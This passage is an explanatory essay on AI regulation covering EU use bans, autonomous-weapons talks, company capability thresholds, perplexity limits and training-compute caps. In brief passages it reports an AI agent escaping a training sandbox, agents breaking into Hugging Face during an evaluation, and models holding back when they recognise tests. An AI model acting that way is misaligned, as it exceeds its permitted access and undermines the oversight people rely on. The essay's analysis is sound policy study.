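Hungary soon tested the boundary between live and recorded footage. In March 2025 its parliament made it possible to ban the Budapest Pride march, and let police use facial recognition to identify people who committed minor offences, such as attending a banned event. Identifying people live would clearly have broken the Act. Civil liberties groups argued that matching photographs soon afterwards was also illegal, because it could be quick enough to frighten people away from the march. A huge crowd marched in June, and the police later said they would not prosecute those who had attended.

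### Guidelines, a new ban and enforcement

Two days after the bans took effect, the European Commission published its interpretation of them, *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, adds that applying Article 5 requires assessing each case individually.

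Companies will probably follow the guidelines anyway, so their details matter. Article 5 forbids using AI to infer employees' emotions, without specifying how the system does it. Under the guidelines, the ban covers only systems that use biometric data, such as faces and voices. An employer therefore may not use AI to detect anger in a recorded call but may use it to detect anger in an email. Other parts of the Act give this interpretation some support, but it leaves employers an obvious substitute for the banned systems.

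In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to add a ban on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. They gave companies until December 2, 2026 to comply. The decision followed a scandal over such images made with the chatbot Grok, and it suggests that a list of forbidden uses needs additions as people find new ways to do harm.

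National authorities enforce Article 5. Since August 2025, six months after the bans began, they have been able to fine an offender up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The enforcement history is therefore short, and several countries were late in appointing an authority. Older laws already covered some of the same conduct. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined the American company Clearview AI €30.5 million for its database of faces scraped from the internet.

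### Autonomous weapons

The AI Act does not apply to military systems, so limits on AI weapons need an agreement between states. Governments have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which contains the ban on blinding lasers. Most proposals would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from the group of government experts that led the talks, described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person set the parameters for its targets beforehand.

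The draft prohibited autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, such as those that are inherently indiscriminate. It also prohibited using any autonomous weapon whose effects could not be anticipated and limited as the law requires. Other autonomous weapons would stay legal if kept under "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To provide that control, states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and make sure that someone can switch the weapon off in time.

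This line adds little because the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate weapons, whoever or whatever aims them. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross asked for two additions so that the text would do more than restate existing law. The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people, and the second would restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The second would rule out targets such as a bus carrying soldiers, which can be lawful to attack but may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes.

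The proposed ban on targeting people covers weapons triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact", the same words that define an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty. It would be much clearer than a rule that depends on whether a weapon can be used lawfully. But armies that want such weapons would have to give up more, which is probably why the ban was missing from the draft.

On September 4, 2026, the experts adopted a final text by consensus. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, and that the group had considered and rejected wording based on its designers' purpose. This avoids a weakness of the laser ban, under which a maker can say that it designed a weapon for something else. But a software update can change what a system can do, and an inspector can't easily tell whether a drone set to fire only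 with its operator's approval could also fire without it.

The chair also distinguished a particular formation that officers have chosen from a class of targets, such as tanks in general. A weapon falls within the definition if it selects which members of a class to attack.

A weapon therefore counts as autonomous if humans don't control it during an attack, but it is legal if they have enough control at other stages. Governments don't agree on how much control is enough, and a rule that each party interprets for itself restrains very little. Turkey stated for the record that the text sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. At a preparatory meeting the following week, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia maintained that each state should decide the form of control for itself.

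At the same meeting, Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. The United States welcomed the definition but wanted several more years of expert work and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced important deletions at the last minute, and called for negotiations on a treaty. France noted that the text lacked, among other things, limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also found the text weaker than expected from the talks but good enough to start from.

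Support for going further was broad. On October 29, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a draft treaty within a year. But the CCW works by consensus, so one government can block a proposal that most others support.

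The Geneva conference ended early on Saturday 21 November. Løvold (2026) describes the final hours in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. At about two in the morning, the draft on the screen contained a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the second phrase was gone. Løvold writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and his account contains more direct evidence against Russia than against the United States.

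The states agreed to draft something by 2028, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that they did not commit to binding rules. Supporters could write a treaty outside these talks, as happened with landmines and cluster munitions. That treaty would probably be stricter, but the countries with the most advanced weapons would probably not join it.

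### What use bans do well

A ban on a use targets the harm directly. Lawmakers don't have to revise the rule on social scoring when models become cheaper or more capable, because an unfair score does the same damage whether it comes from a small program or the most capable model. Companies can still argue about what words such as "disproportionate" mean.

Use bans also bind deployers, the organisations that use an AI system. The employer or police chief who decides to use a system is often the person best placed to prevent the harm, and a limit on model developers would not apply to them. Article 5 also binds developers in most cases, by forbidding them to sell or supply a system for a prohibited purpose.

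The Act also exempts systems built only for scientific research, and most testing and development before a product goes on sale. A university can study how well software reads emotions without asking whether an employer might misuse the results. These exemptions make the bans easier to accept, just as gene therapy companies can support a ban on edited babies because it leaves their own work legal.

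### What they miss

Article 5 works best when a product has one purpose, but a general-purpose model has thousands. A manager can legally ask an ordinary AI assistant to summarize a recorded meeting, but asking the same assistant which employees sounded resentful in that recording is probably illegal. The model's developer could detect the second request only by monitoring what customers ask, and could not detect it at all if the manager downloaded the model and ran it privately.

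In its guidelines, the Commission therefore expects developers of general-purpose systems to build in safeguards against foreseeable prohibited uses. The 2026 ban on sexual images goes further by covering systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent such images. That is sensible, but it turns a ban on a use into a requirement about what a model can be made to do. Someone then has to test the model and decide how often a safeguard may fail.

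A more serious gap is harm that occurs before a system is put to any use. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, and no customer had asked them to do it. The prohibitions in Article 5 do not cover that event or the theft of a model before its release, and the exemption for testing is meant to keep such rules out of the laboratory. The Act deals with some of these risks through separate duties for developers of the largest models, and those duties depend partly on the amount of computation used in training.

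Stricter enforcement of Article 5 would not close this gap, because it is mainly meant to protect people from unfair treatment and surveillance. A country could perfectly enforce every ban in it while a company there trained a model that nobody could control.

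## Thresholds set on what AI models can do

A capability threshold is a level of measured AI ability at which a duty or prohibition begins. Some rules use these thresholds because a model can be dangerous before anyone puts it to a forbidden use. Each threshold combines an ability that people fear, a test used as a proxy for it, a level on that test, and the duty or prohibition that applies once a model reaches that level.

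The AI company Anthropic worked through these steps in May 2025, before it released its model Claude Opus 4. It feared that the model could help people with only basic scientific training to make biological weapons. In one test, some participants planned how to obtain such a weapon with the model's help, while others had only the internet. The plans made with the model scored about 2.5 times as high as the others, below the fivefold improvement that Anthropic had judged would mean a significant added risk. Anthropic still could not rule out the danger, so it applied the duty, tightening security around the model and adding filters on its answers.

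The plans were a proxy, because nobody can safely find out whether a participant would have ended up with a working weapon.

### Red lines and triggers

A red line is a threshold that nobody may ever cross. In September 2025, the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations. More than 200 prominent people signed the call, which asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. Governments look very unlikely to meet that date. The call did not specify the lines, but its organisers gave examples. Several were bans on uses, such as giving AI control of nuclear weapons. Another was a capability threshold, a ban on AI that can copy or greatly improve itself without explicit human permission.

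The safety frameworks that AI companies write for themselves mostly contain triggers rather than red lines. A trigger is a capability level at which a developer must take specified steps, and the developer breaks the rule only by carrying on without taking them. Companies accept triggers more easily because they expect to cross them. They are also under much less pressure to explain away a bad test result at a trigger, where a false alarm means adding unnecessary safeguards, than at a red line, where it means losing the model.

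### OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has a level, "Critical", that works like a red line until OpenAI specifies the safeguards for it, and like a trigger afterwards. A model could reach this level in cybersecurity in two ways. It might find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or it might devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard.

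OpenAI has rated two models Critical, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. In December 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute published test results that it said supported the rating. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed in every attempt.

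The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The test also used one simulated network rather than "many" real ones, so the result supports the part of OpenAI's definition about new attacks better than the part about unknown flaws.

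OpenAI has kept both models on public release, with safeguards against hacking. It strengthened those safeguards and its monitoring when it introduced GPT-6 Astra, according to Outlook Business. The framework allows the models' release if the safeguards are good enough. The British results don't show whether they are, because the institute tested the models with their safeguards switched off, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

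OpenAI did stop work in September 2026, but because of an accident rather than a test score. It paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, a computer environment meant to be sealed off. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes the company as saying that the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

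### Anthropic withdraws a promise to stop

In its first framework, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever its competitors did. It removed that commitment in February 2026. It now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models and a list of safety goals, and says it would consider delaying a model if it were ahead of its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe significant.

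Anthropic gave several reasons. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped while its rivals carried on. The company also said that tests were often too uncertain to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that no company could provide the strongest security in its old plan without government help.

The argument about rivals is serious, since a careful company that stops may leave the lead to a careless one. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and a promise to stop matters only when it is hard to keep. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warned that without fixed lines the danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. In November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the dropped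 commitment as one reason.

Anthropic still makes a promise of a kind. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The promise depends on what the company believes, which outsiders cannot check against a test result. Anthropic has not broken its framework, but this is weak evidence of restraint because the company can change the framework, just as Belgium's parliament kept moving the closing dates of nuclear reactors.

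### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI proposed thresholds for the whole industry. *People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which would loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards.

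The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but the proposal does not say where that threshold should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. In a commentary with the same title, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a fair criticism of the text, which does not yet contain a limit that anyone could break, but it is too harsh on the idea, since a limit that moves only when a developer proves something can still hold the developer back for years.

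### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and in their first stage of training, called pretraining, they learn to predict the next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation:

1. Take a text that the model has not seen in training.
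2. At each point, record the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next.
3. Take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, −ln *p*.
4. Average the results. This is the log-perplexity, *L*, and the perplexity itself is *e* raised to the power *L*.

Suppose a model assigned probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 to the correct tokens in a four-token text. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities average 0.73, so the perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts better, is about 2.1. That is roughly the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely options.

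On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the case for perplexity as the measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He published the scores of 13 OpenAI models on a sample of the company's own code, although this showed competitors where OpenAI stood. According to Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

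Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. He does not know what they will be, and admits that perhaps nobody is testing for them. He therefore wants developers to agree not to cross a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a definite milestone in monitoring AI. His example is a successor to the current method, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In his September essay *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) reported that OpenAI could rely on this method less and less.

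A general score could help with unlisted dangers, which a framework built around particular abilities would miss. The score also changes when a better algorithm gets more out of the same training computation, while a count of that computation does not. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote METR's analysis, called perplexity a natural measure for such limits.

It has several weaknesses as a limit:

**A perplexity limit misses much of what makes models capable.** Don't Worry About the Vase's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from later stages of training, including training in step-by-step reasoning. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score in 2023 would have restrained very little of that progress. Companies that reached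 a perplexity limit could move their effort to these later stages, a clear case of substitution.

**Scores from different companies are not directly comparable.** Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, and the logarithms add up to 690 for each. The model that splits the file into 1,000 tokens scores 0.69, while the one that splits it into 1,300 scores 0.53 and appears to be far past the limit. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models would look misleadingly advanced because they use more tokens per word. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would largely fix this.

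**The score depends on which text the model is tested on.** OpenAI measured prediction of code, so a company could get a worse score by training on less code, without making its model any safer in biology. A shared limit would require testing every model on the same text, which someone outside the companies would have to keep secret so that nobody trained on it. OpenAI also acknowledges that its sample was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the recent acceleration may be partly an artefact of measurement.

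**Nobody knows how the score relates to particular dangers.** Raschka is fascinated by how well perplexity matches models' performance in practice, but perplexity does not measure success at any task. It is also an odd way to express a limit "relative to people", because a 2022 study by Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were already worse at predicting the next token than fairly small language models.

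The "other measurements" Pachocki mentions could address some of these objections if exceeding any one measurement were enough to trigger the limit. If a company had to exceed all of them, it could avoid the limit by staying below one, as Nvidia did with its chips in 2022.

### A speed limit instead of a level

Amodei also wants to slow AI down, but he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits are large, and that developers can make it safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he says slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He thinks that even an extra year or two of safety research now could greatly reduce the risk.

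His November plan outlines legislation that would require developers to assess their models' risks and submit to testing and audits. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, as supervisors already do at some banks. The law would also set speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better AI with little human involvement, and pace progress at the frontier more generally.

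| Threshold | What it measures | What lets a developer go further | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Critical level | Ability to hack hardened systems unaided | Safeguards of a Critical standard | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's rule until February 2026 | Dangerous abilities, such as help with weapons | Safeguards that match the danger | Anthropic |
| Pachocki's common limit | Perplexity and other measurements | A milestone in monitoring | Not specified |
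| Amodei's speed limit | How fast AI improves later AI | Nothing, if it keeps to the speed | Government |

The main attraction of a speed limit is that it does not require anyone to know where the danger begins. On METR's figures, models improving at the current rate would pass through Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 in about seven weeks. If a limit held them to the rate of 2022 to 2025, they would take about eleven months, which would leave far more time to discover what they could do.

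But a speed limit alone would eventually let a company reach any level, whether or not it had learned to control its models, so Amodei's plan also depends on the testing duties. The speed limit also requires a measure of progress, and Don't Worry About the Vase complains that Anthropic prefers tests of particular abilities to perplexity but names no concrete alternative.

Both plans would apply to all the leading companies, so that the careful ones would not fall behind. That is sensible, but it also suits the leaders. Amodei says that coordination would let developers do safety work without giving up commercial advantage, and a company that is behind may see a speed limit as a rule against catching up.

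### Tests that miss and tests that come too late

A test can show that a model has an ability much more easily than that it lacks one. Suppose a model has a 22% chance of breaking into a network on each attempt. If testers give it 12 attempts, there is about a one in 20 chance that all of them will fail, and the testers may conclude that the model can't break in. An attacker needs only one success. According to the AI Security Institute, the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so a criminal group could easily afford dozens of attempts.

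Models may also do worse in tests than they could. Testers may give them poor tools or too little time, and a model that recognises a test may hold back. Pachocki expects models to become better at recognising when someone is testing or training them. Testers can respond by switching off safeguards, as the British institute did, and by first training a copy of the model on the dangerous task, which makes it harder for the model to hide what it can do. A company that seriously doubts whether a model is below the threshold can also act as if the model had crossed it. Anthropic did that with Claude Opus 4, though such a cautious rule will sometimes restrict a harmless model.

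Developers can leave a margin for abilities that grow between tests. Anthropic's 2023 framework called for new tests during training whenever a model's effective computing power had grown fourfold. It is hard to know how large the margin should be when progress comes in jumps. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none of its runs on the British test and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all of them, so a trigger set at a 50% success rate would have given no earlier warning. In April 2026 the institute reported the first model to complete its attack on a small, weakly defended network. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the speed of progress since then surprised the institute.

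Perplexity might be a useful measure for a threshold, because developers can calculate it repeatedly during training and project its future values, so they could stop before the model reached the limit. Tests of particular abilities are harder to use this way, especially if they require weeks of work with a finished model.

A rule that applies only when a company releases a model would also have come too late for the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test. This is a good reason to let evaluators watch training as well as finished models, as Amodei proposes. Someone outside the company could then report an accident, though watching would not by itself stop one.

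### When companies write their own thresholds

The companies have an obvious interest in keeping their thresholds convenient, and Anthropic's dropped promise is not the only change. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the abilities its framework tracks, saying it would address the risk through its terms of use and other rules. The same version let OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI said so publicly and judged that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully. This provision allows the least careful developer to loosen the rules for the others, much as treaty clauses let the interwar navies build larger ships when an outsider did.

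Companies can correctly reply that they know their models best and that governments were slow to write any thresholds. Their frameworks also gave outsiders commitments to hold them to. Critics could object to Anthropic's change in February 2026 only because the company had made the promise in public.

Since January 2026, California law has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. But each developer writes its own framework and can amend it if it publishes its reasons.

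In his September essay, Pachocki calls for turning company frameworks into "widely mandated safety bars", which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. The British hacking test shows how part of this could work. A government institute built the test network in consultation with the country's National Cyber Security Centre and published the results itself. But OpenAI had written the definition of Critical and decided what would happen if a model met it.

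## Caps on computing power used in training

Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model. One of the main attractions of limiting it is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model until some version of it exists. Engineers count training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers that can have fractional parts. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a chip or a data centre.

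Training compute has also tracked how capable models are fairly well. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, trace compute thresholds to scaling laws, the finding that performance rises predictably as developers add compute and data. But Aguirre (2025), in *How to not build AGI*, calls compute a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

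### Counting the operations

The usual rule for a language model is six operations per parameter per training token. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. For each token of text, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports an official example with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens:

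6 × (3.8 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (3.3 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 7.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP

A developer chooses the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, so it can do this calculation before training starts. For instance, a plan for 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

In the other, hardware-based method, the developer multiplies the hours its chips ran by their top speed and by the share of that speed they reached. The model in another official example has only 1 billion parameters but took 370,000 hours on H100 chips to train, for a total of 6.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which implies that the chips ran at about half their top speed. This smaller model used nearly nine times as much compute as the larger one, so a model's size alone is a poor guide to the compute used to train it.

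Deciding which operations to count is harder than counting them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally count all computation that contributes to a model's abilities. If a developer has one model write 100 practice answers and trains another on the best ten, the Commission expects the developer to count the computation behind all 100. The developer can leave out computation used for safety tests, for experiments that only taught its staff something, and for generating model-written data that is publicly available. A developer could therefore lower its total by publishing such data before using it, though its competitors could then use the data too.

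Officials mostly have to trust the totals that developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that no existing regime has an independent technical way to check them.

### Thresholds that trigger duties

So far, laws that use training compute set a threshold to decide which developers have extra duties. They do not forbid anyone to train a large model.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to the government. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, no known model had passed the general threshold by the end of 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

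The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. These duties began in August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that neglect them. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

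California's law sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. It requires developers to publish a safety framework and report incidents, and it forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk (Rahman, 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). Rahman also cites an estimate of 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> for OpenAI's GPT-5, one of the most capable models in the world when it came out in August 2025. If the estimate is right, GPT-5 was below California's threshold.

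### Ceilings that forbid

Several treaty proposals would cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction.

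Their draft forbids training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. For training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, a developer would have to show its code and data to an international body and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed the ceiling by mid-2025, and people had downloaded copies of many of them. The draft therefore lets people keep using existing models but limits further training of them to 10<sup>23</sup>.

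Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They set the cap below the compute used to train the leading models of 2025 because nobody knows how much compute it takes to make a dangerous model, and because they expected better algorithms to produce more capable models with the same compute.

Proponents of a cap cite the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests as a precedent. But 10<sup>24</sup> operations can produce a more capable model every year, whereas a 150-kiloton explosion released the same energy in 1990 as in 1974. The nuclear limit also did little to hinder the American programme, while a cap on training would stop every leading AI developer from training larger models.

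Aguirre, who works at the Future of Life Institute, proposes capping training at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, more than any model had used at the time. He would also limit the speed at which models run to 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s, roughly the combined capacity of 100,000 H100 chips. He wants these limits to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, but concedes that such a blunt limit probably won't stop less extreme but still dangerous systems unless it is quite low.

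| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | What happens above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | 10<sup>26</sup>, or 10<sup>23</sup> for biological models | Developer must report | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> | Extra safety duties | In force |
| California law | 10<sup>26</sup> | Safety framework and incident reports | In force |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | 10<sup>24</sup>, or 10<sup>23</sup> for existing models | Training forbidden | Proposal |
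| Aguirre's ceiling | 10<sup>27</sup> | Model forbidden | Proposal |

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare four treaty proposals, whose ceilings range from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> floating-point operations. This thousandfold range is a sign that people know little about where the ceiling should be.

### More ability from the same compute

Compute thresholds are unusually prone to proxy drift. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a fixed ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> would allow steadily more capable models, and the ceiling would have to fall just as fast to hold ability steady.

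| Years after signing | Compute needed at signing to match a model at the 10<sup>24</sup> ceiling | Ceiling that would hold ability steady |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>24</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 2 | 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| 6 | 7.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> |

Two well-known models fit this rate. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, by the estimate Rahman uses. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later, took 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, less than a sixth as much, and was a better model in most respects. It is well below the EU's threshold, which GPT-4 exceeds.

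Progress can also come in jumps. The same research group estimates that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. A jump like that could immediately make a ceiling nearly two years out of date.

Developers can also save compute by building on existing models. Pistillo and Villalobos examined this and other legal loopholes and proposed a numerical correction for each.

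| Technique | How it works | Proposed correction |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The developer trains an existing model further on selected data | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute |
| Model reuse | A new model learns from an older one | Allow for a saving of up to ten times |
| Model expansion | The developer enlarges a trained model and continues training | Allow for a saving of 20% to 76% |
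| Heavier use | The model spends more compute on each answer | Treat 100 to 1,000 times the efficient amount as saving about 100 times in training |

Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, using an older model as its teacher. Without any correction for reuse, that is a fifth of the EU's threshold. The full correction raises the count to the equivalent of 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, twice the threshold.

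These repairs would close real gaps, but they replace a simple count with a disputed estimate. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their figures come from experiments not designed to measure such savings. A company facing a correction of "up to ten times" would argue for a factor of two. The corrections would also change as techniques improved, so officials would have to keep several numbers up to date instead of one.

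The Commission has since closed part of the gap. Under its guidelines, a developer that merges older models into a new one must count the compute that went into the older ones. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

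### Compute spent when a model runs

A trained model also uses compute each time it answers a question. Since late 2024, developers have greatly improved models' answers by letting them use more compute at this stage, for example to write out long chains of reasoning or make many attempts. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) argues that this could break the whole approach of setting thresholds on training compute.

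By Ord's rule of thumb, multiplying the running compute by ten improves performance about as much as multiplying the training compute by 10<sup>0.7</sup>, or five. Multiplying the running compute by 10,000 is therefore equivalent to multiplying the training compute by 10<sup>2.8</sup>, or about 630. With that much extra running compute, a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would perform roughly like one trained with 10<sup>27</sup>, but its training compute would still be below every threshold now in force.

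Using extra compute to answer a question helps most with problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, and with long tasks that benefit from methodical work. Many techniques for doing this stop helping beyond a certain point, though developers keep raising that point. The extra compute also costs money on every question, so few people could afford it for everything. This expense is only partly reassuring, because someone planning an attack might need just a few very good answers.

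Also counting the compute used to run a model would create a different problem. A training threshold classifies a model once, when its developer finishes it. With running compute included, the same model could be legal on a small computer and restricted in a large data centre, and its developer might not know where customers were running it. Ord describes this as a shift from regulating dangerous objects to having to regulate dangerous uses of them.

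Ord suggests a two-part rule that would cover every model above 10<sup>26</sup>, and also models above perhaps 10<sup>24</sup> that developers have trained to make good use of a lot of computing power when they run. Leading developers now train most of their models that way, so in practice the rule would probably amount to a threshold of 10<sup>24</sup>. Ord admits that a two-part rule would be more complicated and less clear.

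Aguirre's speed limit applies directly to the computing power used to run a model. His ceiling of 10<sup>27</sup> also counts all the computation behind an answer, including earlier AI output that contributed to it. An appendix to his essay, Keep the Future Human, says the count goes back to the last point where a person made "a significant change to the input". That prevents a company from avoiding the ceiling by splitting one huge task among many copies of a model, but someone would have to judge which human changes were significant.

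No government has adopted anything similar. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the EU's AI Act, the revoked US executive order and Britain's non-statutory code in September 2026, and found that none of them imposes duties based on the compute used to run a model. California's threshold is also based on training compute.

### Compute as a first filter

Most defenders of compute thresholds would use them to pick out the few models that deserve close attention, and would then test what those models can do. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that a threshold can prompt an audit before training begins, and that it spares developers of smaller models the expense. Ansari, who is critical of relying on training compute, still considers thresholds necessary as a first screen.

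Like the triggers in company frameworks, a filter does little harm when it catches a harmless model. But it can also miss dangerous ones, so officials need a way to add them, which the EU's Act provides. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a model for designing proteins, even though its training took only 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The revoked American order would have covered ESM3 without a special decision, because its training used ten times the order's threshold for biological models. Setting lower thresholds for particularly dangerous fields is a simple improvement, provided that lawmakers know in advance which fields those are.

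In Europe, the pressure has been to raise the threshold. France and Germany wanted this to reduce the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). About 20 models were above 10<sup>25</sup> at the end of 2024, and by April 2026 observers expected tens more to pass it within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The Commission can change the threshold without a new law but had not committed to doing so, and it was still 10<sup>25</sup> in September.

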